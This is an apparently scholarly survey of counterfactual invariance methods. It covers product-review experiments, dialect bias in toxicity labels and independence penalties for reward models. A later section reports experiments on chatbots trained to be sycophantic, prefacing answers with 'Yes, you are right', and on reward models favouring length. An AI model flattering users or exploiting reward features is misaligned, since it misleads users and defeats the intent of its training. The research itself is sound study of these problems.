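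The tests with real sentiment used star ratings as a stand-in for sentiment and replaced positive adjectives with negative ones, or the reverse. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the clothing task. Veitch and colleagues don't explain this, but the 70 and 30 percent figures may be the reason. To predict "clothing" equally often for positive and negative reviews, a model has to raise its scores for positive reviews and lower them for negative ones, which it can do only by using the sentiment.

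The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association in the test data differed more from that in the training data. In the helpfulness task, it fell below chance when the association was strongly reversed. Accuracy fell less for models with the matching penalty, although they were somewhat less accurate on data similar to the training data.

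Another test used MNLI, a dataset of human-written sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label caused the text. They often used words such as "not" when writing contradictions, and models learn to treat these words as a sign of contradiction. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, with little loss of overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair.

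Veitch and colleagues chose sentiment as the nuisance variable for the Amazon tests because it plausibly has no causal effect on either label, though their own example of the enthusiastic reviewer makes this doubtful for helpfulness. They could still be confident that most of the association between sentiment and the labels was irrelevant, because they had created it by setting different vote thresholds and selecting reviews. Researchers working with ordinary toxicity or preference labels have to decide which associations are irrelevant without having created them.

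### Useful information that invariance discards

A complaint about a scratchy collar is strong evidence that the product is clothing. A model that is invariant to sentiment can't use this evidence, because the complaint would not be there if the reviewer had been happy. Veitch and colleagues give a mathematical version. Let Y be 1 for clothing and 0 otherwise, let Z be 1 for an unhappy reviewer and 0 for a happy one, and let the only available feature X be 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Whenever X is 1, the product is clothing. But for any garment, changing Z changes X, so an invariant model must give the same prediction for X = 0 and X = 1.

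If Y and Z are independent and each is 1 half the time, the best invariant model always gives clothing a probability of 50 percent. A model that answers "clothing" when X is 1 and "not clothing" otherwise is right 75 percent of the time, because it is right in the quarter of cases where X is 1 and in two thirds of the rest. This correlation would hold in new data too, since the complaint indicates clothing in every dataset with this structure. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant model is the safest choice against changes in the association between sentiment and the label only under certain conditions. One is that features affected by both add no useful information.

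The same issue arises with detail in judgments of helpfulness. If enthusiasm leads people to write more detailed reviews, invariance to sentiment excludes the extra detail, even though readers value it. Whether this is right depends on whether one objects to every effect of sentiment or only to its direct influence on readers, and the data can't settle that question.

The independence penalty can exclude more information than invariance requires. Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text unaffected by sentiment is also uncorrelated with it. Suppose a broken zip makes reviewers angry, but they would mention the zip whatever their mood. Mentions of the zip are then correlated with negative sentiment but not caused by it. An invariant model could use these mentions, but a model trained with the penalty may learn to ignore them.

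### The same data with different counterfactuals

The signature is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe it as a fundamental limit of data without paired examples, and Fawkes and Evans showed how large the gap can be.

Suppose every review is about shoes or shirts, and half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are about shoes. A classifier labels negative shoe reviews and positive shirt reviews as helpful, and all others as unhelpful. It therefore labels half of the reviews of each sentiment as helpful, so its predictions are independent of sentiment and the marginal penalty is zero. Yet reversing the sentiment of any review would reverse the prediction.

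Fawkes and Evans make the general argument with one binary nuisance variable, Z, and one binary outcome. Each item is therefore one of four types, with an outcome that is always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z. The table shows two worlds with different shares of these types.

| Type of item | Verdict if Z = 0 | Verdict if Z = 1 | Share in stable world | Share in flipping world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
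| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Same as Z | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Opposite of Z | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Changing Z never changes a verdict in the stable world and always changes it in the flipping world. If Z is assigned at random, the two worlds still produce identical data, because half of the items with each value of Z receive the verdict 1 in both. Mixtures of the two worlds fit the data equally well, so the share of stable verdicts could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. More data of the same kind would not help, because each item appears with only one value of Z. Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independence conditions can guarantee any minimum level of invariance.

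The share of verdicts that can change has a narrower possible range when one verdict is rare. By their formula, if the classifier gives a positive verdict to 10 percent of each group, at most 20 percent of verdicts can change. This limit depends on the low rate of positive verdicts as well as on independence.

The same ambiguity affects continuous scores. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) compares a world in which the two versions of an item always get equal scores with one in which their scores always add up to 1. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each version has the same distribution of scores in both worlds. But if one version of an item scores 0.9, switching to the other version would leave the score at 0.9 in the first world and lower it to 0.1 in the second.

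In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) describes a model that scores an item by subtracting its group's average and dividing by the group's spread, much like grading on a curve. If this model is applied to review length, a positive review scores highly when it is long for a positive review. If lengths in both groups follow a bell curve, the scores are independent of sentiment. Whether individual reviews would keep their scores if their sentiment changed depends on the correlation between their lengths under the two sentiments. Nobody can estimate this correlation, because each review exists in only one version.

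Silva was responding to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), which claimed that the two standards are equivalent. He accepts that they coincide under strong causal assumptions, such as that a nuisance variable shifts every item by the same amount. But even experiments can't verify that assumption, because they reveal only one outcome for each item.

Anthis and Veitch obtained their equivalence partly by assuming that no causal effects cancel out exactly. This is a common assumption about natural data, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is less convincing for a model trained with an independence penalty, because training then rewards cancellation. In the shoe and shirt example, sentiment raises the score for one product and lowers it for the other, and the penalty is zero because these effects cancel.

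*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) examines counterfactual fairness in university admissions and proves that it implies demographic parity when there is no confounding. Under that assumption, evidence that admission rates differ between men and women is evidence against counterfactual fairness, but equal rates do not establish it.

### When only constant predictions are invariant

The earlier point that an invariant model may have to be constant follows from a more general theorem of Fawkes and Evans. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if it uses no variables that the nuisance variable affects.

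There are exceptions in which a model is invariant even though the nuisance variable changes X. Suppose X is a whole number and changing the nuisance variable always adds 2 to it. A model that checks only whether X is odd or even is invariant. But if the change added 1 instead of 2 in even a tiny share of cases, exact invariance would fail. Fawkes and Evans prove that such exceptions have measure zero, in the same sense that a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly one half. They write the condition for invariance as a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the causal model. Such an equation holds either everywhere or almost nowhere, so one causal model in which invariance fails shows that it almost always fails.

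How much this matters for text depends on what counts as a variable. If the whole review is one variable, sentiment affects it, and an exactly invariant model will almost always be constant. If the brand name and the shoe size are separate variables, an invariant model may be able to use them. The theorem also covers every causal model, including those in which a change of sentiment could turn any review into any other. Real language is more orderly, so exceptions may be less rare in practice than the theorem implies.

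The theorem also concerns exact invariance, but a model whose verdicts change in 1.4 percent of cases may be good enough. The experiments of Veitch and colleagues therefore answer part of the objection by showing that the matching penalty can reduce sensitivity in real models, though it isn't guaranteed to. However, they measured this reduction using counterfactual pairs, either exact ones with artificial suffixes or rough ones with swapped adjectives. A developer without pairs can't repeat this check after applying the penalty.

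### Later attempts to guarantee invariance

*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which independence does imply invariance. It uses a weaker definition of invariance, which compares the distribution of predictions over all items that match the observed facts instead of comparing two versions of each item. It also uses a stronger penalty, which makes the prediction independent of both the nuisance variable and other observed variables, given a suitable set of background variables.

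Their guarantee requires a known causal graph and measurements of enough background variables to account for any confounding. It also requires that the random influences on certain variables can be worked out from the observed values. This last assumption rules out the hidden differences between items that made the stable and flipping worlds indistinguishable. Quinzan and colleagues accept that such assumptions are unavoidable and describe counterfactual invariance as "generally untestable in practice from observational data".

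They therefore measured invariance mainly on simulated data, where they could calculate every counterfactual. In one simulation, the nuisance variable influenced the outcome only through another variable. The strongest penalty cut the variance of predictions across counterfactuals by more than 97 percent compared with a negligible penalty. The squared error was still about 40 percent lower than that of a model restricted to variables the nuisance did not affect, so near-invariance preserved information that exact invariance would have discarded. In another simulation, the nuisance variable was a main component of the outcome, and the strongest penalty reduced the variance by only 11 percent.

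Quinzan and colleagues also compared their penalty with that of Veitch and colleagues on simulated data with unmeasured confounding, which violates the conditions of their own guarantee. The two methods performed about equally well. In the anti-causal simulation, doubling the weight of the new penalty lowered the variance from 1.69 to 1.48, while doubling the weight of the older one raised it from 1.71 to 1.88. These differences are not much larger than the reported margins of error. Quinzan and colleagues add that the data can't determine how heavily to weight the penalty, since this depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up for invariance.

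Additional data can help if they come from different conditions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that ordinary data and data from two further environments can determine the counterfactuals if the environments satisfy another assumption. More reviews from the same website would not meet this requirement.

Other recent work makes weaker claims for the penalty. *DISCO* (2025) shows that, in its assumed causal model, independence given the label removes certain indirect and spurious effects from the predictions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) uses the signature theorem to argue that a model with this independence is robust when the association between a text's source and its label changes. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 percent of positive clothing reviews and 80 percent of negative ones. If the texts within each group stay similar, it will still recognise 80 percent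 of clothing reviews when the proportion of positive ones changes. This robustness may be enough for a developer who cares about overall error rates, but it does not require any individual prediction to be counterfactually invariant, so a person cannot use it to determine whether the model would have treated their own text differently.

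## Dialect and annotator attitudes in toxicity labels

Many toxicity labels for tweets in African American English (AAE) seem to be wrong. AAE is a group of varieties of English, with their own grammatical rules, that many Black Americans speak. Annotators often mark harmless tweets in AAE as offensive, so a model that fits their labels perfectly repeats the mistake. This differs from the problem Dixon and colleagues found, where "gay" predicted toxicity because of the mix of comments in the data, and the annotators may have judged every comment correctly.

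### How annotators label African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Neither collection recorded dialect, so the researchers estimated it with an existing statistical model built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race. The model uses the words in a tweet to estimate the probability that the tweet is in African American English or in "white-aligned" English. These estimates are rough, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, describes identifying dialect from written text as contested and warns that it can become a proxy for race.

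The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one. Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Of the tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3 percent of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Of the tweets not labeled abusive, the second marked 26.0 percent and 4.5 percent as abusive, respectively. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

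These correlations alone don't prove that the labels are wrong, because the AAE tweets in a collection might really be ruder. Sap and colleagues assume "a priori" that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they say that testing this would take a deep understanding of the norms around profanity. But they also ran an experiment in which separate groups of crowdworkers rated the same 1,351 tweets. A control group saw only the text, a second group also learned the likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race.

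Workers in the control group answered that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 percent of cases, compared with 33.1 percent in the dialect group and 30.1 percent in the race group. With "maybe" counted as half a yes, the average was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in each of the other two. When workers rated whether the tweet offended them personally, only the instruction about race lowered the average significantly, from 0.33 to 0.25. Sap and colleagues caution that three quarters of the workers were white and that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

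The experiment reduced the bias by telling annotators more about dialect, whereas an invariance method tries to make the model ignore dialect. An annotator who doesn't know AAE may read "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult, but AAE speakers understand it to mean "I saw him yesterday". Jigsaw's Perspective service scored the AAE sentence at 95 percent toxicity and the other at 6 percent. Someone has to know the dialect to see that the two sentences deserve the same label.

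### What annotators believe

The bias may come from ignorance of the dialect or from prejudice. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained harmless swearing, five were in AAE without swearing, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their politics and beliefs, including a scale of racist beliefs that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

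Annotators with higher racist-beliefs scores rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), and those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (r = 0.53). For the AAE posts, the correlation between racism ratings and the racist-beliefs score was only 0.09, and no belief was significantly related to ratings of offensiveness. Based on the squared correlations, the racist-beliefs score accounts for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts and less than 1 percent for the AAE posts. Black and white annotators also did not differ significantly on the AAE posts, but this is weak evidence because only 13 percent of the participants were Black and there were only five AAE posts, all mild.

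In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The AAE posts in this study could contain swearing and slurs, and conservative annotators rated them as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The link between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as strong for AAE posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word (a coefficient of 0.47, against 0.21 for AAE posts in general). Attitudes therefore explain part of the dialect bias, mainly where the wording is contentious. The results for milder posts give little support to the idea that most of the bias comes from prejudiced annotators.

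An annotator's beliefs are not part of the item being rated, so someone has to decide whether they should influence the label. Racist beliefs lower the toxicity ratings of anti-Black posts, and the belief that hate speech is harmful raises them by a similar amount. Most researchers would correct for the first influence and keep the second. That is reasonable, but it requires them to judge which ratings are right, and they can't determine that from the correlations.

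### Removing dialect from the model

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, left the labels alone and tried to hide the dialect from the classifier. Their system has three parts. An encoder H turns a tweet x into a list of numbers, a classifier C predicts the toxicity label y from these numbers, and an adversary D tries to predict from them whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, the adversary learns to detect the dialect, and then the encoder and classifier learn to minimize

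α · L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(H(x)), 0.5),

where L is the prediction error. These two steps alternate. The first term rewards agreement with the human label. The second rewards the encoder when the adversary can do no better than answer "50 percent". Xia and colleagues set α at 0.05, which gave hiding the dialect 19 times the weight of fitting the labels. The aim resembles that of the independence penalty, but a second model looks for the dependence in place of a fixed formula.

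On the larger of the two tweet collections, the share of inoffensive AAE tweets that the classifier called abusive fell from 20.9 to 17.7 percent, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the smaller collection, the share rose from 38.3 to 42.6 percent. Annotators had labeled 97 percent of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, so only 49 counted as inoffensive, and the rise amounts to about two tweets.

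The adversary could still detect dialect well after training. Its accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on one collection and 2 to 5 on the other, and trying to reduce it further made the toxicity classifier much worse. The classifier's decline is hard to interpret because dialect helps predict annotators' labels where they have labeled most AAE tweets as toxic, so a classifier that ignores dialect will score worse on test data with the same bias. Xia and colleagues also tested on 20,000 AAE tweets without toxicity labels, assuming that all were harmless. The false alarm rate of the classifier trained on the larger collection fell from 16.4 to 14.3 percent.

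### Correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares three kinds of remedy on the larger collection. The first trains the classifier together with a second model whose only input is the estimated dialect. The second model already accounts for whatever dialect predicts, so training pushes the classifier less toward learning it. The researchers discard the second model afterwards. The second remedy filters the data without using dialect. One filter, AFLite, removes tweets whose labels simple classifiers predict easily, and another keeps only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to learn.

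The third remedy, from Zhou and colleagues, changes labels. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English. If annotators had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, the researchers relabeled the tweet as non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84 percent of them.

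The first column below gives the share of AAE tweets labeled non-toxic that the classifier flagged as toxic. The other columns come from a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their own race. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Method | False alarms on AAE | White authors flagged | Black authors flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
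| Training with a dialect-only model | 16.1 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| AFLite filter | 16.8 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Relabeling | 12.7 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Training with the dialect-only model narrowed the gap between authors no more than training on a random third of the data. Training on the hardest third produced fewer false alarms on AAE but barely changed the gap. Relabeling did best on both measures, even with a crude translator.

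Relabeling depends on what Zhou and colleagues call their key assumption, that a tweet in AAE and its translation deserve the same label. They note that this fails for identity words, where a swap changes the meaning. But translating a dialect also changes words, and the two kinds of change are hard to separate. GPT-3 turned the n-word in one tweet into "guy" and "fuck with this" in another into "like this". If those expressions are neutral in AAE, the pairs differ only in dialect, but a reader who considers them offensive would say that GPT-3 also removed the offence. So the translator has to decide which words are harmless before the method can correct any labels. Zhou and colleagues strongly advise against using GPT-3 for the translation in practice.

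### Dialect bias in current models

Large language models now do much of the labeling that crowdworkers used to do. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. He wrote 20 confrontational or frustrated messages in standard English and made an African American English (AAE) version of each using nine documented features, such as "ain't" and the omission of "is". The models labeled the AAE versions toxic 9 percentage points more often on average, and 18 of the 19 did so more often than for the standard English versions. All 19 also judged the AAE versions angrier, by 15 points on average.

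In a separate set of short self-introductions, the share of writers whom the models rated as hireable fell by 31 percentage points when the text was in AAE. But when Törnberg changed only the name and not the dialect, all 19 models slightly favoured names associated with Black people. He suggests that developers have trained against discrimination by name because auditors can easily detect it. A test that swaps names, like one that swaps identity words, can therefore miss dialect bias entirely.

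The largest gap, 77 points, was in whether the text had a professional tone, and Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for it. But whether a model should ignore dialect here depends on what the label is for. The label should include employers' prejudice if a sociologist is using it to measure how they hear a message, but not if a company is using it to screen applicants.

Filters can wrongly flag harmless text in AAE and also miss harmful text in it. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators and found that one flagged harmless prompts in AAE, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful prompts in AAE. Lowering every score for AAE would reduce the first error but worsen the second. The bias also extends to reward models, which are trained on preference labels. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models matched human preferences 4 percent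 less accurately on AAE texts and often scored them below equivalents in white mainstream English.

### What equal toxicity rates assume

Without good translations, a developer might turn to an independence penalty, but biased labels undermine the conditional version, which holds the label fixed. Suppose that 10 percent of tweets in each dialect are abusive. Annotators label all of these toxic, along with another 20 percent of the AAE tweets, all harmless, so 30 percent of AAE tweets and 10 percent of the others are labeled toxic. A model that exactly copies these labels satisfies equalized odds, because it treats both dialects alike among tweets with the same label, so the conditional penalty would not correct the bias.

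Demographic parity does rule this model out, since it requires equal rates of predicted toxicity. But a model that flagged 20 percent of the tweets in each dialect, twice the correct number, would also satisfy it. Demographic parity also assumes that the true rates are equal, much as Anthis and Veitch had to assume that race does not affect offending. When Zhou and colleagues compare authors, they similarly assume that people of all races are equally likely to write toxic tweets.

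The assumption that abuse is equally common across dialects may be fair for tweets in general but may not hold in a training set. The smaller collection contains tweets found by searching for terms from a hate speech database. If some of those terms are everyday words in AAE, the search will have gathered many friendly AAE tweets, and abuse could be less common among the AAE tweets than among the rest. Forcing the model to flag both groups at the same rate would then make it flag too many AAE tweets.

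### Reclaimed slurs

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) collected posts containing reclaimed slurs. Annotators judged 15.5 percent of them harmful when assuming that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4 percent when assuming that the writer did not. By contrast, the writer's identity should make no difference when labeling a threat of violence. Because identity is part of the evidence for some posts, a developer can't treat it as a nuisance variable across the whole dataset.

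Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had six to nine members of the relevant community judge 100 texts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether a moderation system should report each text if its author were a member of the community, and whether it should if the author were an outsider. Their two answers tended to match for texts they considered derogatory and differed more often for texts they saw as expressing pride, although the study was too small for these patterns to be statistically significant.

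Perspective reads only the text, so its score can't depend on who wrote it. Chance and colleagues measured the average distance between that score and the share of annotators who wanted the text reported. For the n-word, the distance was 0.14 when annotators supposed an outsider had written the text and 0.42 when they supposed a Black author had. For the b-word, it was slightly smaller when they supposed a group member had written the text (0.18 against 0.22), and for the f-word the two distances were almost equal. By ignoring the writer, Perspective thus behaved as if nearly everyone who used the n-word were an outsider.

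Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, do the opposite of enforcing invariance. Their system estimates from a tweet and the user's profile whether the user belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, then uses that estimate to recognise reclaimed slurs. The profile adds evidence that the text lacks, but the system has to guess people's sexuality or gender identity, and it may fail users who keep theirs private.

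### Disagreement as information

Asking members of the community doesn't produce one correct label either. Chance and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what random labeling would give, and 0.80 counts as high. Agreement never exceeded 0.33 on any question for any slur. Two annotators gave opposite readings of a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé. The annotators disagreed even though they came from a narrow group, networks for people working in AI, that doesn't represent their communities.

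Many researchers now argue that a model should learn such disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys this work, known as perspectivism. Instead of reducing six ratings to a majority verdict, a perspectivist model may predict each annotator's answer, the answers of different groups, or the share of people who would call the text toxic. Invariance methods treat variation from a declared source as an error, whereas a perspectivist keeps the variation and records who it came from. Predicting individuals' answers is difficult because each annotator usually labels few items, as *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) points out.

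Perspectivists still need to separate real differences of view from mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The dialect studies are an awkward test of this rule. Annotators who changed their answers after learning the dialect had apparently lacked a relevant fact, so their first answers look like noise. But if annotators see nothing racist in an anti-Black post because they hold racist beliefs, their ratings count as signal under this rule. A perspectivist model would learn to reproduce those ratings, though few moderators would want them to influence a decision.

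In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues recommend modelling the spread of ratings and leave open whose perspective a moderation system should follow. A model might predict that half of all readers would find a post toxic, and that most readers who know its dialect would not. These predictions are more informative than a single score, but a platform must still choose whose judgment to use when deciding whether to delete the post.

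## Length, agreement and demographic terms in preference labels

A developer has to name an unwanted influence before using an independence penalty to remove it from a reward model. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) named four: the length of an answer, agreement with the user, the topic of a review, and words for demographic groups. They took the penalty that Veitch and colleagues had tested on product reviews and applied it to reward models.

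Wang and colleagues justify this list by calling the model's reliance on each feature a spurious correlation. They say their method lets a reward model learn "true" causality, and they define "true" in a footnote as "the user's belief about what is true". The user is presumably whoever applies the method, since that person supplies the list. The method therefore enforces that person's opinions about what is irrelevant, and some of the four opinions are harder to defend than others.

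### The penalty over length bins

Wang and colleagues had no counterfactual pairs for length, because they considered it very hard to turn an answer of length 100 into the same answer at length 50. They sorted answers into bins by length and penalized differences between the bins. Training minimizes

−Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where y⁺ is the answer that the annotator chose for prompt x and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty for failing to predict the annotators' choices. In the second, P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum covers every pair of bins, so 20 bins give 190 comparisons. This term is zero only if answers in every bin have the same spread of scores.

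The unconditional variant applies the penalty to all answers together, and the conditional variant applies it separately to chosen and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues derive only the unconditional variant from their causal diagram, in which the annotator reads the answer and then labels it. They add the conditional variant because developers mostly care how well a model produces the kind of answer people choose.

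Both variants compare answers to different prompts, so a reward model can avoid the penalty and still favor longer answers. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, so a reward model can raise or lower all its scores for a prompt by the same amount without changing the preferences it predicts. Suppose half of the short answers are paired with a long answer and half with another short one, and likewise for the long answers. When the two answers differ in length, a reward model gives 1 to the long one and 0 to the short one. It gives 1 to both answers when both are short, and 0 to both when both are long. Half of the short answers and half of the long ones then score 1, so the unconditional penalty is zero, even though the longer answer scores a full point higher whenever the lengths differ.

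### Agreement with the user

Wang and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts, by adding this bias to preference data themselves. In each of their 1,727 examples, a user asks a question, suggests an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". The chosen response gives the correct answer. They put the sentence "Yes, you are right." before the chosen response with 80 percent probability and before the rejected response with 20 percent probability. They then trained reward models on these pairs, used the models' scores to train a chatbot based on Llama-3 8B, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt.

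With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the sentence on 92.67 percent of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64 percent and the conditional penalty to 19.78 percent. These figures may exaggerate the change, because a prompt no longer counts as sycophantic if even one of its 50 responses omits the sentence. If all prompts were alike and the responses independent, a fall from 99.8 to 96.8 percent in the share of responses with the sentence would produce the fall from 92.67 to 19.78 percent. This measure can't rule out a far larger decline in that share.

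The conditional variant suits these data because the researchers knew which response was the chosen one before they added the sentence. The label therefore influenced the text, and in that case the signature theorem requires independence within each label. An ideal reward model would give 1 to every correct response and 0 to every incorrect one. Its scores would average 0.8 for responses with the added sentence and 0.2 for those without it, so the unconditional penalty would be positive even though the model ignores the sentence. Among the chosen responses, every score would be 1 with or without the sentence, so the conditional penalty would be zero. Real annotators read a finished answer before they choose, as in Wang and colleagues' diagram, so the conditional variant may not keep its advantage on natural preference labels.

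The experiment also has little to do with what makes sycophancy harmful, because the user's suggested answer is correct in every prompt. If someone thinks the capital of Australia is Canberra but isn't sure, "Yes, you are right" is true and useful, whereas the same reply would be harmful if they had suggested Sydney. The penalty removed a stock phrase that the researchers had tied to the label, but this doesn't show that it can separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. To do that, a reward model has to know which answer is correct.

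### Length and the topics of reviews

Wang and colleagues tested their method for length on real preference data from the Alpaca dataset. They compared 60 settings of it with 56 settings of an older approach, which subtracts points for length from an ordinary reward model's score. Chatbots trained with either variant of their penalty generally did better against the model they had started from than chatbots trained with the older approach.

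They also had the reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt. With heavier penalties, the responses near the top of the ranking were shorter. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reduced length bias. But a model that favoured short answers would violate invariance just as much as one that favoured long ones, and the trend doesn't show at what penalty a model favours neither.

The third test used reviews of restaurants, films and shoes. Wang and colleagues selected the reviews so that all positive ones mentioned a particular topic, such as food, which a model could learn to treat as a sign of praise. The model had to classify each review as positive or negative, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected response. The table gives averages over the three topics tested for each kind of review. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the topic. Bias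 measures how far the topic shifts predictions in either direction, so zero is best.

| Reviews | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, conditional | Accuracy, unconditional | Bias, no penalty | Bias, conditional | Bias, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 70.1 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Films (IMDB) | 73.9 | 57.6 | 88.0 | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Shoes (Amazon) | 67.0 | 82.4 | 65.3 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

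The conditional variant had the lowest average bias on all three datasets, but on film reviews its accuracy fell by 16 points, to not much better than guessing. A model that guesses at random has no topic bias, so the lower bias on film reviews has little value. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work.

The causal argument for using the conditional variant with agreement doesn't show which variant to use here. Each review appears once with the correct label and once with the incorrect one, so every topic is equally common among chosen and rejected responses, and an ideal model would satisfy both penalties. A developer would therefore have to test which variant works, which requires reliable test labels. Star ratings provide these for film reviews, but people's preferences between chatbot answers have no such independent check.

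### Demographic terms and the kidney question

To study discrimination, Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of preference labels on chatbot answers for demographic words and found 35,567 examples that contained them. They sorted these into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three genders and five races. The word lists are crude. "Sophisticated" and "mature" count as signs of middle age, "gay" and "lesbian" belong to the non-binary gender group, and "Middle Eastern" counts as white.

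They tested the resulting chatbots on questions from Anthropic about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Each question describes a person, and "yes" is always the favourable outcome. The explicit questions state the person's age, race and gender, while the implicit ones state the age and give a name that suggests race and gender. The coefficients below measure how strongly each attribute affects the chatbot's decisions, and Wang and colleagues treat lower values as less discrimination.

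| Reward model | Explicit gender | Explicit race | Explicit age | Implicit gender | Implicit race | Implicit age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Conditional | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Unconditional | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |

Both variants lowered the average over all six columns, from 0.121 to 0.084 (conditional) and 0.058 (unconditional). But both raised the explicit age coefficient from 0.007 to 0.018, and the conditional variant also raised the implicit gender coefficient. The implicit age coefficient fell by far more than the explicit one rose. It is odd that they moved in opposite directions, since the two sets of questions state the person's age equally openly. The table gives no margins of error, so the rise of 0.011 may be chance.

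One of the test questions describes a patient by age, race and gender and asks "should they be prioritized for a kidney transplant?" Few people would defend using race here, but people disagree about age. Some would give a 30-year-old priority over an 80-year-old because the younger patient will probably benefit for more years. Others hold that every patient has an equal claim, and that counting remaining years treats old people's lives as worth less. On the first view, two descriptions that differ only in age form an asymmetric counterfactual, and the chatbot ought to treat them differently.

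Wang and colleagues side with the second view by treating a lower age coefficient as less discrimination. Their measure also combines the kidney question with questions about loans and promotions, where age may be irrelevant for most purposes, so it can't distinguish a chatbot that denies loans to old people from one that considers life expectancy when allocating organs. The preference labels can't settle the dispute either, because if annotators had favoured younger patients, the penalty would treat their opinion as a bias to remove.

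### A reward model that separates the features itself

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that a developer can't anticipate every feature a chatbot might exploit. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a chatbot on people's preferences.) Their reward model needs no list of such features during training. It converts a prompt and answer into numbers, then separates these into a block of 128, which alone determines the score, and a block of 512, which is supposed to hold irrelevant attributes such as length and flattery.

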